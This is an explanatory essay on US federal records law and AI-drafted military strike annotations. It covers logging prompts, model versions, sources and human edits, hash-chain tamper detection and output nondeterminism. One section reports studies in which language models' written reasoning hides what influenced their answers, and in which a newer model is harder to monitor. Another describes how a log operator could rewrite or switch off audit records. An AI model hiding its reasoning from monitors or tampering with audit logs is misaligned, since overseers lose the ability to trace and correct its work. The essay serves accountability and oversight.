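# Recording Prompts, Model Versions and Human Edits in Official Military Decision Records

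## Decision records, language models and federal records law

A decision record is the set of documents an armed force keeps to show what it decided, who decided it, on what information and under what authority. In the United States these documents are generally federal records, so the Federal Records Act governs how the military keeps and destroys them. Some of the staff work behind them now involves language models, which generate text in reply to written instructions. A model can draft a paragraph of a target assessment in seconds, and an officer can correct the draft and send it for signature. The signed page looks the same as one written without a model. Records law and military practice both leave open whether the official record should also include the instructions, the name of the model and the changes people made.

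The practical problem arises when someone has to review a decision long afterwards. Suppose a commander signs a justification for striking a communications site, and it describes the site only as part of the enemy's air defenses. Two years later, an investigator learns that telephone service for the nearby towns ran through the same building, and has to find out why the justification didn't mention it. The intelligence reports may have been wrong. They may have mentioned the telephones and the model left them out, or the model may have included them and a person cut the line. It may also be that nobody asked about civilian use. Each of these failures has a different remedy, but the investigator cannot tell from the signed text which one occurred.

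### What a strike file holds and who reads it

The electronic target folder is the core of the file for a planned strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) divides it into eight parts: a heading that identifies and locates the target, a summary of what the target is and why it matters, supporting imagery, an analysis of weapons, aimpoints and likely collateral damage, an assessment after the strike, a list of associated units and people, the commander's objectives, and related information. A full decision record would add the order and any written legal advice. Targets that come up at short notice may have a much thinner folder, because staff have less time to describe them before the strike.

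The standards include a sample folder for an imaginary communications relay center in "Country X", which shows the level of detail. Much of it consists of short dated entries, called remarks. One gives the distances to two mosques, 432 and 600 feet. Another gives the collateral damage estimate, with a suggested weapon, casualty figures for day and night, and the name of a staff sergeant to contact. Another lists the votes of four intelligence agencies that checked the target's description. Two concurred, one abstained, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency concurred with the comment that an area marked "Unidentified Area" on one graphic should read "Recreation Area" and that the collateral damage section should take this into account. The folder also names the rear admiral who validated the target, meaning that he confirmed it met the commander's guidance and the law of war.

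The format therefore preserves a good deal about who approved what, and even one proposed change of wording, but much less about how the sentences came about. None of the eight parts is meant for earlier drafts. The sample has a single source entry for the whole target (a report's serial number, originator and date), and nothing links a particular sentence to a particular report. It also contains what looks like an accidental example of the problem. In one remark, the relay center is 37 kilometers west-northwest of Main City, and in another with the same date it is 32.7 kilometers north-northeast. This is harmless in a made-up template, but in a live folder somebody would have to work out which figure was wrong and how it got there, with little help from the finished text.

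The unit that wrote the folder is often the first to reread it. Under the Joint Chiefs' standards, staff must recheck the graphics for planned targets at least every five years, and the assessment after a strike includes a recommendation on whether to attack again. Other readers may include investigators responding to a report of civilian deaths, inspectors general (the government's internal watchdogs), congressional committees, courts and eventually historians. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists several purposes that any agency's policy on AI material must serve, including helping officials' successors to act, making scrutiny by Congress possible and protecting the rights of people affected by the government's actions. Most of these readers will not remember the events, and some will be unable to find anyone who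 does.

### Language models in targeting and staff work

The best-known American tool is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir produces for the Defense Department (since September 2025 also called the Department of War). Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information and recommends options to human decision-makers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces its spread from an unimpressive Army experiment in 2020 to 20,000 active users in 2025 and licenses at every combatant command by early 2026. It lists the creation of formatted target assignments and execution orders among the tasks such systems can automate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can use the combination to generate target lists, rank them by importance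 and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war. It is unclear whether AI played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab. The department also gives its staff general-purpose models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Neither publication describes a model writing the justification for a particular strike, so there is stronger evidence that models are part of the targeting system than there is about how much of the paperwork they write.

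### From prompt to signature

A language model takes in text and generates more, a small piece at a time, by calculating which pieces are likely to come next. In ordinary use, it does not retain the exchange unless the surrounding software stores it. A draft therefore depends on the input the software assembled, the model itself and the settings it ran under. All of these can be lost within minutes after the officer closes the window.

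The input usually begins with standing instructions, which the developer or the agency writes once and the software adds to every request. The user may never see them. They might prescribe a format, forbid speculation or limit a target description to 100 words. If only the final document survives, a reviewer who notices that the description omits the telephone service cannot tell whether a word limit caused the omission. The same instruction would also have shaped every other description the tool produced that month.

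The officer's own request comes next, with any attached files. (Below, "prompt" means both this request and the standing instructions.) "Describe this site's role in Country X's air defenses" is a reasonable request, but it could lead to an answer that doesn't mention civilians, whereas "Describe every known use of this site" would cover civilian uses too. The Joint Chiefs' sample folder contains both kinds of answer, with one example sentence for a relay center that also carries civilian communications and another for a purely military site. Without the prompt, a reviewer cannot see what the officer asked or how many times. An officer who requested five drafts and used the most confident one leaves the same final document as an officer who used the first draft.

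Many tools search a collection of documents and give the model passages from it along with the prompt. These passages are the retrieved sources. The model may also draw on patterns from its training, but it has no access to a classified report that the search failed to find. Without a list of the retrieved sources, a reviewer cannot tell an intelligence failure from a search failure. Footnotes in the final document only partly replace the list, because they cover only what the draft cited, and the report that matters may have been retrieved but not used. Running the search again two years later will not reliably reproduce the list, because staff will have added, corrected and withdrawn entries.

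The model then produces its output, which a reviewer cannot reliably reproduce later by entering the same prompt. Most systems choose among likely words partly at random, so two runs can differ, and suppliers replace their models with newer versions. The supplier can also change. Klare reports that the government has barred Anthropic from supplying the military, over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role in Maven. A reviewer in 2028 could not safely assume which model produced the output on a Maven screen in early 2026. This is the reason to record a model identifier, which gives the model's name, exact version and settings. The unedited output matters even more, because models sometimes produce claims that appear in none of their sources, and only the raw draft would show that an invented detail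 came from the model and not from an analyst.

One or more people then revise the draft, perhaps over several versions. An edit history records who changed which words, and when. Without it, a reviewer cannot distinguish the model's words from the staff's in the final text, or tell whether an officer removed the sentence about telephones or a lawyer tried to put it back. The absence of edits would also be informative, but it would not show on its own whether anyone had read the draft carefully. A draft sent up for signature unchanged after forty seconds seems to have been approved without real review, but if it was sent up after an hour, a careful reader may have found nothing wrong.

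Finally, the commander signs. An ordinary filing system keeps the signature, the date and the approved wording. These are good evidence of who took responsibility, but they don't reliably show what the commander had seen. The commander may have had the underlying reports open, or may have had only the finished paragraph, without knowing that software wrote the first version.

Investigators need stored records of a language model's share of the work because they cannot interview the model as they would an analyst. An analyst who wrote a sentence may remember the reason for it, or at least which report they were using. A model asked afterwards why it wrote something produces new text, which may be plausible but has no dependable connection to the earlier draft. Past practice does count against keeping everything. Staff officers drafted target descriptions for decades without filing their rough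 notes, their telephone calls or the sentences they crossed out, and nobody thought the decisions undocumented.

### The duty to document and the definition of a record

The Federal Records Act applies to this material through two provisions in Title 44 of the US Code. Section 3101, the first section in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*, requires the head of each agency to make and preserve records with "adequate and proper documentation" of, among other things, the agency's policies, decisions and procedures. An agency can therefore fall short by never recording how it reached a decision or by losing the record. The records must also provide the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's activities. The section does not define "directly affected", but in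 ordinary English the phrase covers a family whose house was hit.

Section 3101 does not settle what counts as "adequate" documentation of a strike decision. A signed justification with its intelligence reports is arguably adequate, since it contains the reasons the commander adopted, but arguably not if nobody can say where a stated reason came from. The section seems to give better support for keeping the sources behind a draft, which bear directly on the grounds of the decision, than for keeping every prompt an officer tried and abandoned.

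The other provision, section 3301, is the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*. Recorded information, in any physical form, is a federal record if it meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. It must also be preserved, or "appropriate for preservation", by that agency as evidence of the government's activities or for the informational value of its data. Until 2014 the definition was a list that ran from books, papers and maps to "machine readable materials", a phrase Congress had added in 1976. The present text covers information that people create, manipulate, communicate or store digitally. A prompt that an officer types on duty and the system saves is therefore almost certainly recorded information, and it plainly concerns public business.

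That leaves preservation as the point of dispute. The statute covers material "appropriate for preservation" as well as material an agency chose to keep, so an agency cannot take something outside the law by deleting it quickly. But deciding what is appropriate for preservation requires a judgment about value, and people can reasonably differ about the value of a prompt. The National Archives takes the position in its guidance that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

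The definition of a federal record applies to classified and unclassified information alike. It covers information "regardless of form or characteristics", and its two exclusions, for library and museum material kept for reference or exhibition and for duplicate copies kept for convenience, do not mention classified information. A secret target folder is therefore as much a federal record as an unclassified travel claim. Classification restricts who may read the folder and where the military may store it, but the military must still keep it.

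According to the National Archives, each agency has the principal responsibility for deciding what counts as a record, in light of its own business needs and practices. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can overrule the agency, because the Archivist's determination binds every federal agency under section 3301. A records schedule is an approved rule that sets how long an agency must keep a given type of record and when it may destroy it. The National Archives issues general schedules for types of record that many agencies share, and agencies propose their own schedules for the rest. An agency may not destroy a record that no approved schedule covers.

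Section 3106 requires the head of an agency to notify the Archivist of any actual or threatened unlawful destruction of records, and to seek the recovery of unlawfully removed records through the Attorney General. If the agency head does not act within a reasonable time, or seems to be involved, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must tell Congress. These duties apply only to records, and an agency needs no schedule to delete material that falls outside the definition. The agency makes the first judgment about whether its own prompts and drafts are records, though a reviewer may later want to examine that same agency's decision. The Archivist can overrule that judgment, but this power is of little use if the software erased the material before anyone outside the agency knew it existed.

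## What a full log of one AI-drafted strike annotation would contain

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of exchanges with an AI system. The drafting software has to write it as the exchanges happen. The following example is invented, including the people, the site, the intelligence report and the model.

A military lawyer, Major A, has to assess the civilian harm to expect from a night strike on the annex of a communications relay station. The drafting tool's search finds one relevant source, Surveillance Report 118: "Nobody seen in the annex on three nights. Cloud hid it on four others. Displaced families may be sleeping there." The model's first draft includes all of this. Major A asks for a single sentence, and the second draft describes the annex as "empty at night", which goes well beyond the report. Major A notices part of the problem and rewrites the sentence to say only that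 surveillance saw nobody in the annex on three nights. The commander, Colonel B, approves it. The approved sentence is accurate about the surveillance on those nights, but it omits the four cloudy nights and the families who may be inside.

| Field | Entry 1: first draft | Entry 2: second draft | Entry 3: human edit | Entry 4: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Major A | Major A | Major A | Colonel B |
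| Time (6 March, UTC) | 14:02:10 | 14:05:41 | 14:09:03 | 14:31:20 |
| Prompt: user's request | "Draft the legal annotation on expected civilian harm from a night strike on the annex." | "Cut this to one sentence for the summary line." | – | – |
| Prompt: standing instructions | Version 7: "Use only the sources supplied. Start with the conclusion." | Version 7 | – | – |
| Model identifier and settings | Requested: drafter-latest. Answered: drafter 2.3. Temperature 0 | Same | – | – |
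| Retrieved sources | Report 118, version of 5 March, full text | Same text, sent again | – | – |
| Output | "Expected civilian harm at night is low. Surveillance saw nobody in the annex on three nights. Cloud hid it on four others, and displaced families may be sleeping there." | "Expected civilian harm is low because the annex is empty at night." | – | – |
| Edits | – | – | Deleted "the annex is empty at night". Inserted "surveillance on three nights saw nobody in the annex" | – |
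| Approval | – | – | – | "Approved as edited" (wording of entry 3) |

The model's mistake is realistic. The closest measurements come from medicine, where a doctor's "possible pneumonia" expresses uncertainty, as the caveat in Report 118 does. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three language models summarize clinical documents for other clinicians. When the summaries included a condition, they kept its original degree of certainty only 43 to 46% of the time. The models turned 38 to 42% of these conditions into definite statements and added doubt to only about 2%. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share that kept the original degree of certainty to 56 to 63%.

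These rates may not apply to targeting. The test used fairly small models from 2025, and over a third of its phrases were plain denials such as "no evidence of", so the rates don't measure only lost caveats. But the great majority of the errors overstated certainty, which is the more dangerous kind of error in an estimate of civilian harm.

### What a reviewer could infer from each field

The first draft shows that the tool had returned the full caveat three and a half minutes before Major A asked for something shorter. If the log held only the second draft, Major A would seem to have received an overconfident sentence and toned it down. The first draft doesn't prove that Major A read the caveat, but an investigator who saw it would know to ask whether Major A had.

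The user field identifies the account that was used, which helps an investigator find the person to question. If officers on a shift share a login, it may lead to the wrong person. The investigator can use the times to put the events in order and to compare them with records outside the log, such as when a new intelligence report arrived.

The user's request shows that a person asked for one sentence. Without it, a reviewer might think the model had shortened a careful paragraph into a careless sentence unprompted. The standing instruction to start with the conclusion may also have contributed to the fault. If many annotations show the same fault, the remedy might be to rewrite the standing instructions, but a log that records only "version 7" helps with this only if somebody has kept the text of that version.

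The model identifier has two parts because Major A's tool requested "drafter-latest". That name points to whichever version the supplier currently offers, so it can mean one model in March and another in June. The log therefore also has to record the version that responded. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend giving a version to everything else that shapes the output, including prompt templates, search indexes and safety filters, and logging who changed each one and when. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model always picks the word it calculates as most likely.

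The sources need version dates too. Suppose that on 9 March an analyst updates Report 118 to read "Four families have slept in the annex since 1 March." A reviewer who opens the report two years later may conclude that Major A ignored a plain warning. The version date would show that the warning was added later, but the reviewer also needs the old text, which the database may have overwritten. The log should keep a copy of the passages the model received or point to an archive that does. The exact passages matter because search tools often send the model only part of a document. If the tool had sent only the first sentence of Report 118, the model would not have received the caveat.

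The edit field shows that Major A recognized "empty at night" as too strong, but not why Major A only partly corrected it. Major A may have known of another report that ruled out the families, or may have been in a hurry. The approval entry ties Colonel B's decision to the exact wording, so nobody can later attach the signature to a different sentence. A fuller log would also record whether Colonel B opened Report 118 before approving.

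These entries would be worth reading even if the strike had harmed nobody. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations and a failed plan may still have been the best available. In this case, harming nobody would have been luck, and the next annotation might lose its caveat in the same way.

Existing designs differ in how much text they keep. The sample software from Ojewale and colleagues records hashes (short codes computed from the text) of requests and responses, with an optional preview, because they want logs to hold as little sensitive material as possible. That would be too little for a strike log, because a hash of the first draft could confirm that a surviving copy was genuine, but nobody could recover the sentence about the families from it. *KYA* (2026), a design for auditing AI agents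 (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), keeps the full prompts and responses, along with tool calls and human approval decisions. A strike log needs the full text in at least one place, though which fields are federal records is a separate question.

Standard formats already cover some of this. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes a document's history as entities, activities and agents. In the example, the second draft is an entity, its generation is an activity that used Report 118, and Major A is an agent. PROV is well suited to recording the links between a sentence, its sources and its editors, but it does not itself stop anyone from altering them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an Internet-Draft (a working document that may become an internet standard) that sets out an audit format for AI agents with built-in protection against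 such changes.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and with a good function such as SHA-256 nobody can in practice find a second text that matches. Each log entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

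$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *KYA* traces such logs to work by Bellare and Yee in 1997.

A toy version can be checked by hand. Each hash is the last two digits of $7h_{i-1} + w_i$, where $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and $w_i$ is the number of words in the text that entry $i$ adds or approves (29 in the first draft, 12 in the second, 15 in Major A's full sentence and 3 in "Approved as edited"). With a starting value of 10, the first hash is 7 × 10 + 29 = 99. The second is 7 × 99 + 12 = 705, which becomes 05.

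Now suppose that someone wants to hide the warning and deletes the last sentence of the first draft, which leaves 16 words.

| Entry | Original words | Original hash | Words after deletion | Hash after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 99 | 16 | 86 |
| 2 | 12 | 05 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 53 | 3 | 94 |

A checking program recomputes the first hash, gets 86 instead of the logged 99, and reports a mismatch at entry 1. If the forger also changes the stored 99 to 86, entry 1 passes, but the program then uses 86 to check entry 2, gets 14 instead of the logged 05, and reports a mismatch there. The forger has to replace every later hash, and the last one becomes 94. A real hash function would also catch changes that keep the word count the same, such as "low" for "high", and would cover every field, including the times and the source versions.

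However, a person with full control of the log can replace all the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another design for AI agents, states that only a hash stored elsewhere can reveal a complete rewrite. If an inspector general had received the number 53 on the afternoon of 6 March, the rewritten chain ending in 94 would not match it. The inspector general would need only the number, so the annotation could stay where it was. An outside copy of the latest hash would also reveal that someone had deleted the last few entries, which the chain alone would not, because a shortened chain is still consistent with itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log under the operator's own control still requires trust in the operator, and discusses outside timestamps as one remedy. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, the mainstream tools for tracing AI agents assume a cooperative operator.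 That assumption is reasonable for their users, who mostly want to find software faults, but it is a poor one for an inquiry into the operator's own conduct.

Hash chains protect log entries from later changes, but even an outside copy of the hash doesn't make the entries true or complete. If Major A had written the first draft with another tool and pasted it into this one, the log would begin with the request to shorten it, and every hash would match. The hashes would also match if the software recorded "drafter 2.3" when an older version had answered, or if a programmer had switched off logging for some users. Checking that the entries are accurate and complete requires testing the software and comparing its log with other records, such as the supplier's own record of requests.

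In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a hash of the text instead of the text itself, so the operator can erase the text when its retention period ends and the chain can still be verified. A reviewer could then prove that Major A had received a draft at 14:02, but could no longer read it.

### Whether a log lets anyone replay the decision

With ordinary software, the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, which removes chance from the choice of words, so an exchange may not replay exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), through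 the phrase "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then change. The answer to Major A's second request could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at 14:05.

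*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change the output. The effect was especially strong in models that write out long reasoning before answering. An exact replay might therefore require logging the hardware and the server's workload, which reviewers would not otherwise need.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the size of the group no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. A military customer could probably get repeatable output with a similar slowdown if it kept the same model, software and type of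 processor available for as long as reviews might take.

For most reviews, exact replay would not be worth the effort, because the log already contains the second draft that Major A saw. It would be more useful as a check on the log itself. If rerunning the logged request on a repeatable system reliably produced a different sentence, some part of the entry would have to be wrong, so replay could expose a false entry that the hash chain had accepted. Replay covers only the model's part and cannot reproduce Major A's judgment about what to restore or Colonel B's decision to approve.

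### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

The log shows that Major A asked for one sentence and that the next draft had no caveat. It doesn't show whether the request caused the loss, since the model could have fitted the caveat into one sentence and might have dropped it from a longer text too. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

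Many current models write out reasoning before their answer. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Defense Department to preserve this reasoning, together with other logs, so that outputs are "explainable and auditable". But the reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the answer. If the log for the second draft included the line "The user wants brevity, so keep the main finding," a reviewer would probably accept it as the reason, even if something else had influenced the answer.

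Researchers test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. An early test of this kind in 2025 found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three scoring methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even so, for most of these models, a reviewer could not safely conclude that something had no influence just because the reasoning does not mention it.

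The reasoning can still contain evidence that the answer lacks. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which those 12 models had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A log that kept only the answers would have lost this evidence in more than half of the cases. The study used a keyword search, so it counted passing mentions of the professor even without an acknowledgement that the opinion had influenced the answer. This matters less to an investigator, who can still follow up a passing mention.

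Major A's problem is closer to summarizing than to answering multiple-choice questions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents whose claims conflicted with the models' training. The models sometimes changed a claim without flagging the change. When GPT-4o did this, its reasoning most often discussed structure and style and never mentioned whether the claim was true. The problem nearly disappeared on subjects where the models had no firm prior belief, and a model presumably has none about who sleeps in a particular annex. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often a model would distort Report 118, but it shows that logged reasoning can look normal when the summary is wrong.

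The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a slightly different question, such as one where the patient is older but otherwise the same. The explanations helped for 18 models, removing between 11 and 37% of the errors that the observers (five other models) made without them. Written reasoning gave similar results. But between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. These results support keeping the reasoning as a source of leads, but not relying on it to explain a single contested strike, because a reviewer with one explanation cannot easily tell whether it is misleading.

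The value of written reasoning also depends on the model, and some of the newest models are harder to monitor through it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes when it does. Davies and Bearman also explain why developers may withhold the raw reasoning, including the risk that competitors train their own models on it. Unless the contract requires the full text, a military log might contain only the supplier's summary.

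Experimenting is a better way to find out why the caveat disappeared. *Thought Branches (2025)* studies the influence of hints by running a model many times from different points in its reasoning, which can reveal effects that are not mentioned in a single run. A reviewer could do a simpler experiment by taking Major A's second request from the log and running it 500 times as it stands, 500 times with "two sentences" in place of "one sentence", and 500 times without the instruction to start with the conclusion. If the caveat vanished in 450 of the original runs but only 40 of those with two sentences, the length limit would be the likely cause. Variation between runs would not prevent this comparison, because the reviewer is measuring how often the caveat disappears.

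The experiment requires the exact request, the standing instructions, the retrieved text and the settings, which are all in the log. It also requires drafter 2.3, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then. A proposed registry of military models would help only if someone also kept the models usable.

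## The National Archives memorandum of August 2026

The military has no general duty under records law to keep drafter 2.3 running, because the National Archives does not count unmodified commercial software as a federal record. It is less clear whether the military must keep the log itself. The main guidance on this is memorandum AC 11.2026 of 21 August 2026, which William Fischer, the acting Chief Records Officer for the US government, sent to agency records officers. In the National Archives' view, using an AI platform does not by itself create a record, so whether the material is a record depends on how the agency then uses and keeps it.

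The memorandum lists six circumstances for agencies to consider: whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in making a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, had control over it, or must keep it to meet a business or legal need. It doesn't weight these circumstances or set how many must apply, so two careful records officers could disagree about a prompt that meets four of the six.

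The memorandum is guidance, so it cannot change the statute or the regulations. The National Archives warns on its *Memos to Agency Records Officers (AC Memos)* web page that the memos do not necessarily represent its current guidance, though this warning is probably aimed at the older ones. Chris Marcum wrote on Mastodon that there seems to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy (Marcum, 2026).

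### What counts as a record

The memorandum gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only for the user's convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results the agency never acts on |
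| Logs | Captured by the agency and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept to refresh an employee's memory, or never acted on |
| Meeting notes | Circulated, or serving as the official record | Made for the user's own recollection |
| Software | Models, algorithms and code written by or for the agency | Commercial applications such as Gemini and ChatGPT, unless significantly modified |
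| Data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Data the government does not own |

The memorandum's exclusion for commercial software covers only the program, so an officer's exchange with ChatGPT goes through the same test as an exchange with any other tool. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* incorrectly reported that "uses" of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records. The exclusion also stops applying if the agency modifies a commercial product so heavily that its code becomes unique. A model that a contractor had retrained for targeting might therefore be a federal record, and the military would then need an approved schedule before discarding it.

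The prompt and output lines both require storage in an agency system, although the six circumstances include integration into agency systems as only one factor among several. The National Archives' reading of the statutory words "made or received" partly explains this. An employee "makes" whatever they create in the course of their duties, so an officer makes a prompt wherever the software stores it. Information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude generates and passively retains is not necessarily "received" until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system. If the exchange exists only on a supplier's server, the prompt meets the first condition of the statute, but the output may not.

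Two scenarios illustrate the test. In the first, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform some questions and turns on logging in case she needs the answers later. Her assignment changes focus and she never uses or shares the answers, so they are probably not records. In the second, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and pulls that employee's log for an investigation. The agency's filing plan requires such material in the case file, so the log has become a record.

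A strike annotation falls between the two. Major A's exchange with the drafting tool shaped a document that a commander relied on, so it was clearly more than abandoned research, but no investigation was under way at the time.

### The test applied to a strike annotation

The approved annotation is clearly a record, since Major A wrote it in the course of official business and Colonel B relied on it. It is less clear whether the underlying material is also a record.

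The prompt to cut the draft to one sentence had an official purpose, because it was a step in writing legal advice. It is probably a record if the tool also saved it on a server that the command runs. If the tool saved nothing, the prompt does not fit the description of a likely record, even though it had the same effect on the annotation. The case for treating the standing instructions as records is stronger and does not depend on the log, because they arguably count as code written for the agency or as documentation of how the platform operates.

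Report 118 is clearly a record of the unit that produced it, but it is less clear whether the copy that the tool sent to the model is also a record. As long as the intelligence database holds the same version, the copy is presumably a convenience duplicate, which the statute excludes. Once an analyst overwrites the report, the copy is the only evidence of what the model received, so it is hard to classify as a duplicate. The memorandum covers copies of agency records used to train a model, but it has no entry for copies fetched to answer a question.

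If the system saved the first draft, the saved copy is probably a record, though this is arguable. The draft never left Major A's screen, and the National Archives counts some uncirculated preliminary drafts as non-records. It also excludes query results that the agency does not act on, but Major A acted on this draft by asking for a shorter version.

The memorandum does not mention edit histories. If Major A sent the annotation to Colonel B with the changes visible, those changes are very likely part of the record because they went to another official for a decision. If Colonel B received only the edited sentence, the deleted words "the annex is empty at night" remain only in a draft that nobody else saw.

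The model identifier has the weakest claim of the five to being a record. Documents about the purchase and general operation of an AI platform are likely records, so the contract file will show that the command bought the drafter tool. It probably won't show that version 2.3 answered at 14:05. That fact is in the log, and the National Archives holds that a log does not become a record merely because it is retained inside an AI system.

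A prompt that an agency system saves and an officer uses for official work is probably a record, but the log in which the system saved it probably isn't until somebody uses the log for something like an investigation. The National Archives does not explain which rule applies when the prompt exists only in the log, so it is unclear whether the military may delete the log freely. Suppose the tool clears its log after 90 days, and a report of civilian deaths arrives on day 120. If the command treated the log as a non-record, it followed the rules, but the investigation that would have made the log a record came a month after the log was deleted. The security department in the second scenario avoids this problem because it chooses when to start looking.

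Some products also let individual users turn logging on and off. Under the memorandum, a log is likely a personal file if an employee keeps it only as a memory aid and nobody circulates it or uses it to make decisions. If the drafting tool is one of these products, whether the first draft survives may depend on a setting that Major A chose for unrelated reasons.

A command can remove most of this uncertainty in advance. The National Archives gives the example of employees who answer public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Their agency may require them to save every prompt they use to search for records, in case they later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. A command could adopt the same rule for prompts used in strike annotations, for much the same reason. The prompts would then be "preserved" in the statutory sense from the start.

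### Working files under the older regulation

The regulation on working files, 36 CFR 1222.12, was written with human drafts in mind. It requires an agency to keep a preliminary draft or rough note as a record if it meets two conditions. The creator must have circulated it or made it available to other employees for an official purpose, such as approval or comment. It must also contain unique information, such as substantive annotations, that adds to a proper understanding of how the agency made a decision.

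The first draft of the annotation easily meets the unique-information condition, since no later version mentions the displaced families. It fails the circulation condition on the ordinary reading. If Major A had sent the draft to an intelligence officer to ask whether it was right, it would have met both conditions, and the command would have had to keep it.

It is debatable whether a model's draft belongs in this category. The regulation seems to be written for a person who writes something for their own use and may throw it away. Major A did not write the first draft, and the National Archives discusses information that AI creates on outside platforms under "received". On that view, the draft is more like a contractor's paper than an officer's jottings, and few lawyers would call a contractor's draft of their legal advice a rough note. The memorandum does not draw this conclusion, however,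 and a records officer could fairly reply that a model is a writing tool and that Major A creates whatever it produces.

### Transitory and intermediary records

Even if the drafts and prompts are federal records, the military may not have to keep them for long. The National Archives points agencies to two items in General Records Schedule 5.2. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy these when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which an agency uses to create a later record and may destroy once that record exists. Going by these descriptions, the first draft looks like a clear example of an intermediary record, and the tool could delete it at 14:31, when Colonel B approved the final wording.

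The schedule is narrower than the summary. According to the introduction to the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), these records "do not document significant decisions or actions an agency takes". Both items also exclude records that an agency needs as evidence of decision-making. The memorandum repeats neither limit. The Department of Energy's copy, *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which the department updated in August 2026, has the same introduction, so the limit on significant decisions was still in force when the memorandum came out.

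The schedule's only listed exclusion is for paper and other source records that an agency has digitized, which a different schedule covers. The list does not include military operations, legal advice or AI.

Destroying the draft would be reasonable if the approved annotation kept everything of substance in it, because the annotation would then document the decision and the draft would document only the wording. But the draft contains a warning that the annotation lacks. Anyone who later asked whether the command knew about the families would want the draft as evidence of how the command decided, so the better reading is that neither item covers the draft. A records officer who relied on the memorandum alone could easily conclude that one of them does.

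Uploaded files raise a similar problem. In its answers to common questions about the schedule, the National Archives places "input records" under item 020. These are the sources of the information in an electronic system, such as a paper form that a clerk types into a database. Once the clerk has typed everything in, the form has little further use. A language model's answer contains only a selection from the report an officer gives it, and a reviewer would want to check that selection, so the report remains useful even though it may look like an input record.

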